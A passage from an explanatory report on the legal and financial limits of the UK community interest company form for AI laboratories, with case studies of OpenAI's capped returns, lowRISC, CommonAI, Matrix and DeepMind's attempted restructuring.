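Funds that look for a social purpose also want shares. Bethnal Green Ventures, which backs "tech for good" companies, gives each new venture £60,000 for 7% of its equity, according to Osborne Clarke, the law firm that advised it. If one of those companies reached a value of £100m, the stake would be worth £7m (ignoring later share issues), enough for 116 more investments of the same size. Under the dividend cap, the stake would pay for about 40. Such a fund may accept that, but it would have less money for its next group of companies.

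### Options for staff

Technology start-ups often pay staff partly in share options, which give them the right to buy shares later at a price fixed today. If the company does well, staff can buy shares at the fixed price and sell them at the higher market price. A start-up can use options to hire people whose full market salary it could not afford.

A CIC limited by guarantee has no shares, so it cannot grant share options. A CIC with shares can grant them as part of fair pay, but they are worth less than options in an ordinary company. Suppose a researcher at the example laboratory receives an option to buy 1,000 shares at £100 each, the price the first investors paid. If the laboratory were an ordinary company and its shares rose to £2,000, the researcher would gain £1.9m before tax. In a CIC the shares might rise to £700, for a gain of £600,000. The researcher would also have to find another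 buyer, because the laboratory can pay only £100 to buy back each share.

Founders have the same problem with what respondents to the CIC Regulator's 2013 consultation called "sweat equity", a share in the company's growth in return for early work at low pay. CIC founders' sweat equity is worth much less than that of founders of ordinary start-ups.

The laboratory could make up the difference in cash, since no percentage cap applies to salaries or bonuses. For 100 researchers with the same options, that would cost £130m. In an ordinary company, most of this money can come from whoever buys the shares, but the CIC would have to pay it all itself and show that the work justified it. It could spread the payments over several years and tie them to results, but that would help little in the early years, when it had no profits and most needed to hire.

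There is no good data on how many researchers would turn down a CIC for this reason. Some accept lower pay at universities and charities, so a laboratory with an attractive purpose could probably recruit a small team without offering share options. It would be much harder to recruit hundreds of people when competing companies offer them millions of pounds in shares.

### Tax reliefs that favour shares

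The government subsidises investment in young companies through the Enterprise Investment Scheme (EIS) and, for the youngest, the Seed Enterprise Investment Scheme (SEIS). An individual who buys shares under EIS can deduct 30% of the cost from their income tax bill, or 50% under SEIS. They can set any remaining loss against other income or gains if the company fails, and they pay no capital gains tax if they sell the shares at a profit after three years.

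Technology firms use these schemes heavily. In 2024–25, companies raised £1,575m under EIS and £276m under SEIS, according to HMRC's *Enterprise Investment Scheme and Seed Enterprise Investment Scheme* (2026). Information and communication companies received 35% of the EIS total and 42% of the SEIS total.

HMRC's *Venture capital schemes* explains that investors must buy new ordinary shares that carry the full risk of loss, which excludes every CIC limited by guarantee. A CIC limited by shares can qualify if it meets the other conditions, and its investors may then be able to claim tax relief. The common statement that CICs get no tax reliefs is therefore true only of the company's own tax bill.

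But the reliefs are worth less to investors in a CIC. Suppose someone invests £10,000 in the example laboratory under EIS. The £3,000 deduction and the relief on a loss are the same whether the laboratory is a CIC or an ordinary company. The exemption from capital gains tax at 24%, however, saves £45,600 if the shares rise to 20 times their price, as in the ordinary company, and £14,400 if they rise to seven times their price, as in the CIC. EIS also leaves dividends taxable, and investors in a CIC are more likely to rely on dividends because their shares are harder to sell.

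EIS would not pay for a large laboratory in any case. Tax Adviser's *ATT and CIOT recommendations on tax support for entrepreneurs* (2026) reports that two professional bodies for tax advisers welcomed an increase in the scheme's limits. Since April 2026 a research-intensive company has been able to raise up to £40m through EIS over its lifetime, but the example laboratory's first investors provided £100m.

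### What happened when CICs had their own relief

The government introduced Social Investment Tax Relief (SITR) in 2014 because many social enterprises could not use EIS. It offered the same 30% deduction and covered loans as well as shares, so investors could use it to back a CIC limited by guarantee. It closed to new investment in April 2023, according to HMRC's *Enterprise Investment Scheme, Seed Enterprise Investment Scheme and Social Investment Tax Relief* (2024).

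Social Investment Tax Relief (SITR) is the closest thing to an experiment on why CICs attract so little investment. In the 2013 consultation, one respondent argued that the main obstacle was the lack of a tax incentive, not the dividend rate. The next year, ministers introduced SITR and also abolished the limit on each share's dividend. If the lack of an incentive and the dividend limit had been the main obstacles, investment should have risen sharply.

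HM Treasury's *Social Investment Tax Relief* (2021), a summary of responses to a review, put the total raised under the scheme at £11.2m by about 110 organisations, including charities and community benefit societies as well as CICs. In the last year the paper covers, 40 organisations raised £5.9m through the scheme, while companies using the Enterprise Investment Scheme (EIS) raised £1,957m.

The Treasury's 2019 call for evidence, *Social Investment Tax Relief*, repeated its forecast that the relief would cost £35m in 2018–19. Because the relief was worth 30% of each investment, that cost implies about £117m of new investment. Organisations raised £4.5m that year, about 4% of the implied figure.

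The relief had problems of its own, so this is not a clean test of the CIC form. About three-quarters of those who commented on access said the relief was difficult to use. One professional body asked 100 of its members about it, and none had heard of it. An organisation could raise only £1.5m under the relief over its lifetime, had to have fewer than 250 full-time staff, and could own no more than £15m of assets before the investment. Those limits would have made the relief almost useless to a fast-growing AI laboratory.

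Some respondents to the review attributed the low investment to asset locks and low gains, which they said put investors off even with the relief. This is consistent with the ten-company fund calculation. But most social enterprises were also seeking small sums, with a median of £80,000 in 2017, according to a Social Enterprise UK survey that the Treasury quoted. A venture fund would have little interest in a deal that small, whatever the company's legal form. So the shortage of venture-backed CICs probably reflects which companies choose the form at least as much as how investors treat them.

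### Permanence, foreign investors and the name

A CIC can give up its status only by closing or becoming a charity. That is awkward for start-ups, which often change their plans. A company might begin by making software for hospitals and then find that its best customers are banks. It could probably remain a CIC by spending its profits on a community purpose, but it could not drop the caps on payments to investors if the banking product needed £50m of investment.

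The form is also likely to confuse foreign investors. American funds often ask a British start-up to become the subsidiary of a new American company, so that they can own a familiar kind of share. A CIC's shareholders could swap their shares for shares in the American company, but the British business would still be a CIC. It could pay its new parent no more than 35% of its distributable profits, and the fund's lawyers would have to explain why. Nobody seems to have surveyed foreign investors about this, but in 2013 even British investors and advisers were widely mistaken about whether CIC shares could rise in price, and Americans are unlikely to know the rules better.

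Advice to founders may also discourage them from forming CICs. *Setting up a legal entity for impact* (2025), a set of slides from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists an asset lock, regulation, "no tax reliefs" and limits on distributions among the features of a CIC. The summary is fair, but these features would attract few people who hope to raise venture capital.

The name is probably a smaller problem, because a fund that expected to make 20 times its money would accept it. The compulsory "community interest company" or "c.i.c." could suggest a village shop or a charity more readily than a developer of advanced AI. The Regulator of Community Interest Companies received seven complaints in 2024–25 involving confusion between CICs and charities, more than on any other subject. But seven complaints among 37,000 companies is very weak evidence that the name puts off customers, let alone investors.

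### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tried to raise large investments while capping investors' returns. It began as a non-profit in 2015. *OpenAI LP* (2019) announced a new company, controlled by the non-profit, that could sell stakes to investors and staff. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors.

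OpenAI's original cap and the CIC cap work very differently. The table shows the most that the example laboratory's investors, who put in £100m, could receive under each cap if the laboratory paid out all it could each year and spent the rest on its purpose.

| Distributable profits over the laboratory's life | Cap of 100 times the investment | Cap of 35% of profits |
|---|---|---|
| £1bn | £1bn | £350m |
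| £10bn | £10bn | £3.5bn |
| £28.6bn | £10bn | £10bn |
| £100bn | £10bn | £35bn |

Under OpenAI's cap on the multiple, investors take everything until they have received £10bn, and nothing after that. The CIC cap limits investors' share from the first pound of profit but never ends their payments. Most successful companies would therefore keep far more for the community under the CIC rule. OpenAI's rule would keep more only in the extreme case its founders had in mind, where one laboratory makes an enormous fortune from AI.

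As a company raises more money, a cap on the share of profit also gets tighter for each investor, while the total allowed under a cap on the multiple grows unless later investors accept lower limits. Suppose the example laboratory raises another £1bn before its profits have grown. Its investors have now put in £1.1bn, but it can pay them only £70m a year, a return of 6.4%. In an ordinary company they could receive £200m, or 18%. If the new investors instead had the same 100-times limit as the first ones, the total payable to all investors would rise from £10bn to £110bn.

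OpenAI's cap on investors' returns did not last. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to let the limit rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years. Investors then made their money conditional on larger changes. Those who put in $6.6bn in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, could cut its planned investment from up to $40bn to $20bn if the restructuring was not complete by the end of 2025.

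In *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (2025), OpenAI said it would replace the capped stakes with ordinary stock. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a cap had made sense when one laboratory might dominate AI, but not when there were many strong competitors. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the board and received about 26% of the shares.

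Investors will sometimes accept a cap on returns, as Microsoft did when it committed about $13bn to OpenAI. But that cap was so high that it would matter only after extraordinary success, and investors pressed to remove it once such success began to look possible. Their demands were hard to refuse because they could invest in other AI companies instead.

A CIC could not agree to investors' demands to remove its dividend cap, because neither its directors nor its members have the power to do so. The law is designed to prevent this, and it would have protected the public's share in a case like OpenAI's. But investors who would have asked OpenAI to change its terms would probably either not invest in a CIC or ask it to put the profitable business in a separate, ordinary company.

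### The sums that leading AI companies raise

Even an investor happy with modest returns would have trouble funding a leading AI company through a CIC. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The sale raised about $81bn, or £60bn at $1.35 to the pound, which is more than 1,500 times the estimated investment in all CICs.

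Suppose a CIC raised $81bn and its new shareholders wanted annual dividends worth 10% of their investment, or $8.1bn. Even if they owned every share, the company would need distributable profits of about $23bn a year, because its dividends are capped at 35% of those profits. An ordinary company would need $8.1bn. In practice, new shareholders usually own only a small part of a company, so they would have to share that 35% with founders and earlier investors.

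A CIC can borrow any amount at an ordinary commercial rate, but loans would not close the funding gap because lenders expect interest whether or not the research works. A young laboratory with no steady income would struggle to borrow £100m, let alone £60bn. Investors buy shares in such companies because a large gain on one can make up for losses on the rest, but a CIC's dividend cap removes much of that gain.

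### Laboratories that can do without venture capital

Many AI organisations do not need to train the largest models. A laboratory that tests other companies' models, or builds tools for hospitals, could cover its costs from contracts. If it earned £20m a year, spent £19m and wanted to reinvest the whole £1m surplus, the dividend cap would not affect it. Founders who never intended to sell would also give up very little, since they would lose only a profit they did not plan to take.

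The large health CICs work this way. Companies House's *An introduction to community interest companies* (2023) describes their services as worth millions of pounds. These CICs show that a CIC can employ hundreds of people and manage complicated work without venture capital. But they are an imperfect model for an AI laboratory, because many came out of the NHS with existing staff and patients, whereas a new laboratory would have to hire researchers and pay for computing power before winning its first contract.

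Social enterprises also seem to have become less worried about finance. In 2011, 44% of those surveyed by Social Enterprise UK called finance a barrier to their sustainability, according to evidence quoted in the HM Treasury review. By 2017, only 17% called obtaining loans or share capital a barrier. The surveys covered other social enterprises as well as CICs, and their questions may have differed, but the results do not suggest that many companies badly needed venture capital.

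Some founders are attracted to the CIC form partly because it deters some investors. A few respondents to the same review worried that outside investors would not share a social enterprise's values and would weaken its purpose. The dividend cap discourages people who mainly want a high return, so a CIC's investors are more likely to care about its work. However, the founders need to be confident that they can manage with the money these investors will provide.

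That confidence can be misplaced. The Game Change Project, a CIC in mid-Wales that teaches practical skills to young people, expected to fund itself through paid work for the local authority. The work never came, so it turned to grants, donations and sponsorship, which have served it well. An AI laboratory that had already committed to £100m of computing power would find it much harder to change how it was funded.

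## Pairing a CIC with ordinary companies: lowRISC, CommonAI and Matrix

Some technology founders have got round the shortage of investment by keeping the CIC and the investors in separate companies. The CIC, usually limited by guarantee, looks after technology that many businesses need, such as a chip design or a messaging standard. Ordinary companies build and sell products that use this technology, and raise venture capital. The dividend cap does not affect their investors, who have put no money into the CIC.

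The companies support the CIC with fees, grants or engineers, even though it will never pay them a dividend, because sharing the work saves them money. Suppose four manufacturers each need a security component that costs £20m to design. If they split the cost of having a CIC design one that all of them can use, each spends £5m and saves £15m. The saving adds to the manufacturers' own profits, which are not capped.

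A design that only those four could use might well fail the community interest test. Publishing it solves that problem, and the asset lock permits a free release.

### lowRISC and the OpenTitan chip

Gavin Ferris, Alex Bradbury and Robert Mullins founded lowRISC at the University of Cambridge in 2014, according to the university's Department of Computer Science and Technology. They wanted companies to share chip designs the way programmers share open-source software, which anyone can read, copy and change. lowRISC is a CIC limited by guarantee, and a private donation and a grant from Google supported its early work.

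lowRISC was very small for years, and in May 2019 it announced that it had grown from one full-time engineer to five (lowRISC, 2019). By about 2023 it employed 30 people in five countries, according to *lowRISC*, a short account by members of its board and an academic in Munich (Drewry, Eckert and colleagues). Ferris worked unpaid as chief executive for five years before stepping down in 2025, as lowRISC (2025) noted when it named a successor.

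*Lowrisc C.i.c*, a CorpSignals company-data entry, lists lowRISC's accounts for the year to October 2024 as those of a small company. To qualify, lowRISC had to meet at least two of three limits: turnover below £10.2m, a balance sheet below £5.1m and fewer than 50 employees. It has therefore probably never handled anything like the £100m that the example laboratory raised.

lowRISC's main project is OpenTitan, which began in 2018 and produces designs for a kind of chip called a root of trust. When a computer starts up, this chip checks that nobody has tampered with the software. It also stores secret keys. A computer's other security features depend on it, so buyers have good reason to want a design they can inspect. Google was a partner from early on, and others have included the chip makers Nuvoton and Winbond, the disk-drive companies Seagate and Western Digital, and the university ETH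 Zurich.

#### Money and membership

lowRISC publishes its designs under licences that let anyone use them for free, so it can't charge royalties. lowRISC instead lists long-term support from Google and philanthropists, government grants, membership fees, engineering contracts and paid technical support. It also owns NewAE, a company that sells tools for testing the security of hardware. Because lowRISC owns all of NewAE, any profits that NewAE distributes go to the CIC.

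lowRISC reserves some of what it produces for paying members. Anyone may sell a chip based on the published OpenTitan design, but getting a chip made and certified is hard, and members get private documents and checklists that help. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Introduces New Membership Tiers and Deliverables to Accelerate Deployment* (2026) set out three main levels of membership. Only the highest, gold, includes use of the OpenTitan name. Universities and other non-profit bodies can join for free. The membership benefits give companies a reason to pay towards a design they could legally use without paying.

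#### Who owns and controls OpenTitan

Under OpenTitan's *Technical Charter*, lowRISC owns the project's trade marks and has ultimate ownership of its code repositories, social media accounts and web domains. Contributors keep the copyright in their work, so lowRISC does not own most of the design. They also grant a permanent licence to the project and to everyone who receives the design, so if Google left, it could not stop others from using what its engineers had written.

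The charter also discourages patent disputes. A company that sues over patents in the design loses its licence to other contributors' patents in it.

Google has one of the four votes on the board that runs OpenTitan. The others belong to Nuvoton, the German security company Giesecke+Devrient and lowRISC. Decisions need the agreement of at least 75% of those voting, so when all four vote, any three can outvote the fourth.

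Google has more influence on lowRISC's board. The directors must approve any change to the project's charter or goals, and they appoint a project director who can single-handedly reject technical proposals. In early 2026 two of the five directors were Google employees, according to lowRISC's *Team* page, so they needed only one other director for a majority. In May lowRISC (2026) announced a new chair, Andrew Wallace. If everyone else stayed, the board now has six directors, and the two from Google would need two others for a majority.

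In an interview for Pulse 2.0's *lowRISC*, Ferris argued that OpenTitan had succeeded only because its partners trusted lowRISC as a steward, and that they trusted it because of its "regulated, non-profit status". Ferris had an obvious interest in saying so, and a charity might have earned the same trust. But competing chip makers probably prefer to leave a shared trade mark with a company that has no shares for one of them to buy, even if control of a company limited by guarantee can change in other ways.

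#### The chip and the companies that sell it

The first chips reached customers after seven years of development. Google Open Source Blog's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March 2026 that Chromebooks containing one, made by Nuvoton, were on sale. Google also expected to start using the chip in its data centres later that year and had begun work on a second version. A ten-year venture fund that had backed the project at the start would have had about three years left to sell its shares.

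Other companies have used parts of lowRISC's work. Microsoft based a security design of its own on the Ibex processor. The chip start-up Rivos, which raised $250m in 2024, has put a version of OpenTitan into production.

The best example of venture capital alongside the CIC is zeroRISC. Dominic Rizzo, who founded the OpenTitan project, started the company in 2023 to sell chips and security software based on OpenTitan, according to SiliconANGLE's *ZeroRISC raises $10M to expand open-source silicon security platform* (2025). Its first $5m came from investors led by Cambridge Angels, as lowRISC's *The OpenTitan coalition continues to expand as the technology approaches commercial availability* reported when zeroRISC joined the project. It raised another $10m in 2025, bringing the total to $15m, according to SecurityWeek's *ZeroRISC Raises $10 Million for Open Source Silicon Security Solutions*.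 If zeroRISC were one day worth $1bn, its shareholders could keep the whole gain, and the CIC would get only whatever fees zeroRISC had agreed to pay.

Owning the OpenTitan name does not give lowRISC a monopoly on open chip design, even among people who have worked on OpenTitan. For example, zeroRISC does not have to bring its next design to lowRISC. It has no seat on the current project board, and in March 2026 it released its own open-source cryptographic hardware and software, developed with the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and a Taiwanese research institute. The same Max Planck institute also works on Pavona, another open chip project. GlobalPlatform hosts Pavona, according to the Max Planck Society's *The path to quantum-secure hardware*.

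#### Relying on Google

Google is unusually well suited to backing this kind of company. It needs security chips for its own computers but doesn't earn its money by selling them, so it loses little when a competitor uses the design. It also gains a choice of suppliers, because any manufacturer can make the chip.

lowRISC still depends on Google, which is a long-term funder, the first large customer for the chip and the employer of two lowRISC directors. If Google withdrew its support, the published design would still be free to use, but lowRISC might have to lay off some of the engineers who test and fix it. lowRISC's other grants and contracts reduce that risk, but it is hard to tell by how much without a breakdown of its income by source.

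### CommonAI

Several of the people behind lowRISC have since tried a similar arrangement for AI. Ferris, Mullins, Mike Halsall and the computer scientist Andy Hopper, then lowRISC's chair, call themselves Cambridge AI Venture Partners. They launched CommonAI with the investment firm Anthemis in September 2025 (Anthemis, 2025). Ferris became chief executive of CommonAI's CIC, and Hopper became its chair.

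CommonAI has more parts than lowRISC, and its plan included investors from the start. CommonAI CIC develops basic AI technology with its members. A separate company, CommonAI Compute Ltd, arranges cheaper access to the specialised chips that AI systems run on. Anthemis planned to raise a series of CommonAI-branded funds to invest in start-ups, beginning with one for AI in heavily regulated industries such as finance and healthcare.

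Anthemis could gain from this without a share of the CIC's profits. If the shared technology saved a start-up £2m and made it more likely to succeed, the fund's shares in that start-up would be worth more. The fund could sell them at whatever price it could get.

#### Programmes and delayed release

Companies, engineers, academics and investors join the CIC as members and take part in "programmes", each covering one technical area. One deals with the cost of running AI models. Another, High Assurance, develops technology for uses where mistakes would be serious, as Mishcon de Reya's *CommonAI* (2026) explains. The law firm helped design the structure and had also worked on OpenTitan.

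Members can build the results into their own commercial products. These results may include models, weights, training data and hardware designs. CommonAI plans to make some of them open source after a delay, so members get a head start.

The delay gives companies a reason to join. If outsiders received everything on the same day as members, a start-up could wait for others to pay. OpenTitan deals with the same problem by publishing the design and charging for help with it.

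The length of the delay matters a great deal in AI, because a model that newer ones replace after two years would be almost worthless to the public by then. A chip design may be useful for ten years, so the public loses little by waiting two. Neither Anthemis nor Mishcon says how long the delay will be, and Mishcon refers only to "some" open-sourcing, which leaves CommonAI free to keep part of the technology for members.

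The law limits that freedom. If hardly anything reached people outside the membership, the CIC could fail the community interest test. Early access is also worth money, so the asset lock applies to what members pay for it.

#### The Scaling Inference Lab

CommonAI's largest known backer is the government, through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious scientific projects. CommonAI (2026) announced in February that ARIA had joined as a member. ARIA made an initial grant of £16m, part of a £50m commitment, to set up the Scaling Inference Lab. The full commitment exceeds Brabners' estimate of the total investment UK CICs have received.

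The lab tests ways to make inference cheaper. Inference is the work a computer does when someone uses a trained model, and it accounts for most of the computing cost of AI systems in operation. ARIA had been funding new kinds of hardware since 2024, aiming to cut the cost of large-scale AI more than a thousandfold. But a chip that works well on a laboratory bench may save very little once it shares memory, power and network connections with hundreds of others, so the lab puts new components into complete racks of equipment, runs realistic work on them and compares them with commercial systems. It plans to build a new experimental rack every six months.

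By September 2026 it had its first three clusters, according to ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026). One tests whether cheap or old graphics chips can run models usefully if each chip handles one stage of the work. Another combines different kinds of chip and gives each the tasks it does best. The third tests whether switches that route data as light remove delays between machines.

ARIA described these experiments without giving performance results, but the grant was only seven months old. In June 2026 the government committed at least another £20m to expand the lab. ARIA was recruiting a director whose job would include making the lab sustainable, so its long-term funding was evidently not settled.

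Under the membership agreement, ARIA both funds and leads the lab. ARIA wants cheaper computing for the country and does not sell AI products, so it has little reason to keep the results private. But its priorities could change with a new government or programme director. A CIC that had hired staff and rented data-centre space based on a £50m commitment would then have to find another backer quickly.

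#### The company that supplies the computers

The announcements by Anthemis, CommonAI and Mishcon leave out who owns CommonAI Compute Ltd. Suppose it makes a profit of £10m a year. All of that can go towards shared technology if the CIC owns the company, or to private investors as dividends if they own it. Either arrangement would be legal as long as the CIC did not overpay for computing or supply the company with technology too cheaply.

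At the launch, Ferris described the CIC as "unconflicted". That depends partly on whether any of its directors have a financial interest in the compute company or the planned funds. A director with shares in a supplier would have to declare them, and CommonAI could reassure its members by publishing who owns each company that uses its name.

### Matrix and Element

Matrix is an open standard for online messaging. As with email, people using different apps and servers can write to each other. Matrix's inventors released it in 2014 and later set up a CIC, the Matrix.org Foundation, to look after it. They also founded an ordinary company, now called Element, which sells messaging software and hosting based on Matrix and has raised venture capital.

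For years Element paid for almost everything. By late 2022 it was spending $400,000 a month on the core technology, while donations from everyone else came to $6,000. Element's employees had written more than 90% of the code. Other companies sold their own versions of the free software to governments and large businesses, sometimes winning contracts over Element, and many contributed nothing.

The Foundation responded by selling memberships, which ranged from £2,000 a year for a small organisation to £500,000 for platinum, the highest level. Members could vote for representatives on a new governing board, which would advise on priorities and spending. The Foundation's directors, known as the Guardians, kept final control.

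#### What happened to the code

In October 2023 the Foundation's position looked strong. Simmons, its new managing director, listed the trade mark, domain name, specification and main software among its assets in *A letter from the Managing Director*, and noted that nobody could extract them for private benefit.

The copyright arrangements seemed to add further protection. A company that wants to change the licence on existing code needs permission from everyone who owns part of it. Outside contributors to Matrix kept their copyright, so relicensing, which Simmons called "a deliberately impossible task", would have required the agreement of a very large number of people. Element assigned the copyright in its own contributions to the Foundation so that it could not use its position as the main author to take control.

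The Foundation's existing code would stay available under the Apache licence, but that licence lets anyone copy the code, improve it and release the improvements on different terms. In November 2023 Element announced that it would do this with Synapse, the most widely used Matrix server program, and with another server program, Dendrite. It moved development to its own repositories and began releasing new versions under the Affero General Public License. Under that licence, a company that modifies the program and runs it as an online service must offer its modified code to the users.

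Element also asked outside contributors to sign an agreement that lets it sell their work under other licences. A business that does not want to publish its changes can therefore pay Element for a commercial licence. This gave Element a way to earn money from companies that had been using its work for free.

The asset lock did not apply to any of this, because the Foundation did not transfer anything. It still owned the old code and the copyrights that Element had assigned to it. But server software needs constant security fixes and improvements, and the people who could provide them worked for Element, so a copy of Synapse from 2023 became less useful every month. The Foundation now runs its public server on Synapse Pro, Element's commercial version, to save money.

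Element had a reasonable case. The new versions are still open source, and Element could not go on paying for nearly all of the development while its competitors paid for almost none. If Element had run out of money, the Foundation would have owned all the code but had hardly anyone to work on it.

A stricter licence from the beginning would have given the Foundation more control. With the Affero licence and the necessary rights from all contributors, it could have sold the commercial licences itself and paid programmers with the income. But fewer companies might have adopted Matrix on those terms, and Element's investors might have been less willing to spend tens of millions of dollars improving it.

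#### The Foundation's finances

Matrix has been successful by most measures, but not financially. The Foundation's *2025 Annual Report* counts 190 million known users on the open network, 1.15 million of them active each month. According to the report, more than 60% of EU countries use or are trialling Matrix in some part of government.

The Foundation nevertheless lost £310,596 in the year to October 2025, 35% less than the year before, as revenue grew by 38%. The Foundation's costs appear to have been £910,821, which would put revenue at about £600,000. It had four full-time employees, received no grants and had stopped maintaining its connection to the workplace messaging service Slack because it could not afford to.

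The Foundation had also lost one of its two gold members. The other is Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com. By its own estimate, Automattic accounts for half of the Foundation's revenue, though the original gold fee of £200,000 would be a third of the £600,000 revenue. If Automattic left and costs stayed the same, the yearly loss would rise to between £510,000 and £610,000.

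Even these figures understate how much the Foundation relies on Element. Element pays for its platinum membership partly with services, and its contribution does not appear as revenue. Element's employees provide security, legal, financial and design work for free or at a fraction of the cost. Two of the four Guardians, Matthew Hodgson and Amandine Le Pape, co-founded Element, and Le Pape has also been acting managing director since Simmons left. The Foundation lists independence from Element among the things it would spend more on if it had the money.

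None of this means Element has misused its position. Its founders created Matrix and may well care about it more than any outside director would. But Element provides the Foundation's lawyers, which would be a problem if the two disagreed over the standard.

### What stayed inside the CICs

| | lowRISC | CommonAI | Matrix.org Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured | OpenTitan name and accounts; permanent licences to the shared design | Shared technology from member programmes, some of it open after a delay | Matrix name, domain and specification; server code up to 2023 |
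| Outside the CIC | Partners' products, customers and most of the copyright | Members' products and Anthemis's investments | Element's staff and customers; newer server code |
| Main backer | Google | ARIA | Element, with Automattic the largest source of cash |
| Position in 2026 | Chips on sale in Chromebooks | First test clusters set up | Widely used standard, short of money |

Names and specifications have turned out to be the easiest things for a CIC to keep. Maintaining a trade mark does not take a large team of engineers, and a standard is useful only if everyone follows the same version. When Element moved its software elsewhere, it still had a strong reason to follow the Foundation's specification, because its customers wanted to exchange messages with other Matrix users.

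Code is harder to keep, because its value depends on who will write the next version. lowRISC has done better than the Matrix.org Foundation partly because it employs engineers who can do that work. Ferris told Pulse 2.0 that lowRISC needed its own engineering skills and could not merely coordinate other people's. Their backers' incentives probably matter as much. Google uses OpenTitan chips and benefits when other companies help to improve them. But Element sells Matrix software and competes with some of the companies that use the Foundation's free code.

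An AI model is much closer to code than to a standard, and it goes out of date faster. If the example laboratory had split in two at the start, a guarantee CIC would hold its name and safety tests, while an ordinary company would raise the £100m, employ most of the researchers and train the models. If the company became worth £2bn and the CIC's tests were worth £20m, the asset lock would cover 1% of the combined value. The company's investors could also replace its directors, abandon the safety tests and release whatever they liked.

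The founders could write agreements that give the CIC more than that. The company could promise it a licence to every new model, so that it isn't left with only the old ones. The company could also pay a royalty. At 5% of £500m in yearly sales, the CIC would receive £25m a year, which it could use to hire its own researchers instead of relying on the company's goodwill. The CIC could also own shares in the company. A quarter of a £2bn business would be worth £500m. The lock would stop the CIC from giving those shares away, but its percentage would shrink if the company issued more shares to other people.

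The CIC's strongest control over the company might come from owning the laboratory's name. The CIC could license the name on condition that an outside evaluator tested each model before release, and withdraw the licence if the company skipped a test. The company would then have to trade under another name, and customers who had chosen the laboratory for its reputation would notice.

All these terms would have to be in place before the company raised money. Investors about to put in £100m would read the agreements closely, and some would offer less or go elsewhere. A paired CIC is likely to be easiest to fund when it controls the least valuable part of the laboratory. Investors would object least to a CIC that held only safety tests, since every developer needs those and few expect to make large profits from selling them. They would object far more to one that could publish the company's best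 model.

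## Moving an existing laboratory into a purpose-bound company: DeepMind's plan

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, for $600m in 2014, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid*. From 2015 DeepMind's founders spent years trying to regain some independence and bind the laboratory to a public purpose, but Google turned them down in 2021. Their attempt is the closest thing to a test of whether a laboratory that already has an owner could become a CIC.

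### What Google promised in 2014

DeepMind wanted Google's money and computers, but its founders attached conditions to the sale. 9to5Google, citing a profile in The Economist's magazine *1843*, reported that the founders negotiated limits on what Google could do. Google also promised an ethics board, which would control any artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at almost any mental task) that DeepMind built, according to an Economist report cited by Analytics India Magazine. Outsiders learned very little about the board, not even who sat on it.

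*Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a 2026 commentary, recalls that Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, sold the company with a condition about military use. It contrasts this with a recent agreement that it says lets the US Department of War use Google's models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons.

The effectiveness of conditions like these depends on who can enforce them. Google owned DeepMind, so if DeepMind was the other party to the contract, Google controlled both sides of it. Founders who had signed in their own names could have sued, but they would have been suing their employer.

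### The global interest company

*The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the founders tried next. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours and also drew on Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder who had fallen out with Hassabis. The book therefore probably covers the founders' side of the talks better than Google's. The negotiating papers do not appear to be public.

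One early proposal was a nine-person board with three DeepMind insiders, three people from Alphabet (Google's parent company) and three independents. Alphabet's three members would have needed two more votes for a majority.

The founders later proposed a "global interest company", limited by guarantee, with no shares and no dividends. Despite the similar name, no source found says that it was to be a CIC. Its protections would have depended on its articles and its contracts with Google.

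The founders also sought to raise $5bn elsewhere, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1bn. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which summarises parts of the book, reports that lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let the laboratory go. By 2018 there was a term sheet, a usually non-binding summary of a deal's main points, under which Google would have provided $15bn over ten years.

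That deal never took effect. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks in late April. According to Singh's summary of the story, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021), DeepMind's leaders had suggested several options, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure that non-profits use. They instead got an ethics board, made up mostly of Google executives, to review the laboratory's work. DeepMind replied that it had operational autonomy, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. That may well have been true, but an owner can withdraw operational autonomy at any time.

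### What CIC status would have added

Suppose Google had agreed to the global interest company, and the nine people on the proposed board were also its only members, with one vote each. In a plain guarantee company, seven of the nine could usually have deleted a ban on private distributions. Alphabet's three, the three insiders and one independent could have removed the ban and handed the technology back to Google. Any three members could have blocked the change, so the independents could have protected the ban on their own, but only if all three voted against removing it.

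In a CIC, even a unanimous vote could not have removed the asset lock. This would have mattered most for whatever DeepMind licensed to Google. Suppose the $15bn had also bought Google an exclusive licence to all the laboratory's inventions from those ten years. The directors of a CIC would have needed to believe that $15bn was the licence's market value, whereas the board of an ordinary company limited by guarantee, with no lock in its articles, could have agreed without considering whether the price was fair.

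Nobody could have known that in 2018. If the inventions had a 90% chance of being worth $5bn and a 10% chance of being worth $200bn, the licence was worth $24.5bn on average. At a price of $15bn, the laboratory would have given away $9.5bn. A cautious board would probably have offered a narrower licence, which Google might not have wanted.

An exclusive licence could also have made it harder to pass the community interest test, because research solely for the benefit of one company fails it. DeepMind is closer to failing than its reputation for open science suggests. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 show that it earns its income by doing research for other companies in the Alphabet group, which paid it £1,325m that year. Published work such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would have helped DeepMind pass, but the founders would have had to guarantee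 that such work continued.

CIC status would not have kept DeepMind's technology out of weapons, because the asset lock allows a company to license its technology to an army at the market price. The founders would have needed to ban weapons use in the objects clause and in every licence, including Google's. An ordinary company limited by guarantee could have adopted both bans, but its members could have changed its objects without a regulator's approval.

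### Whose consent the founders needed

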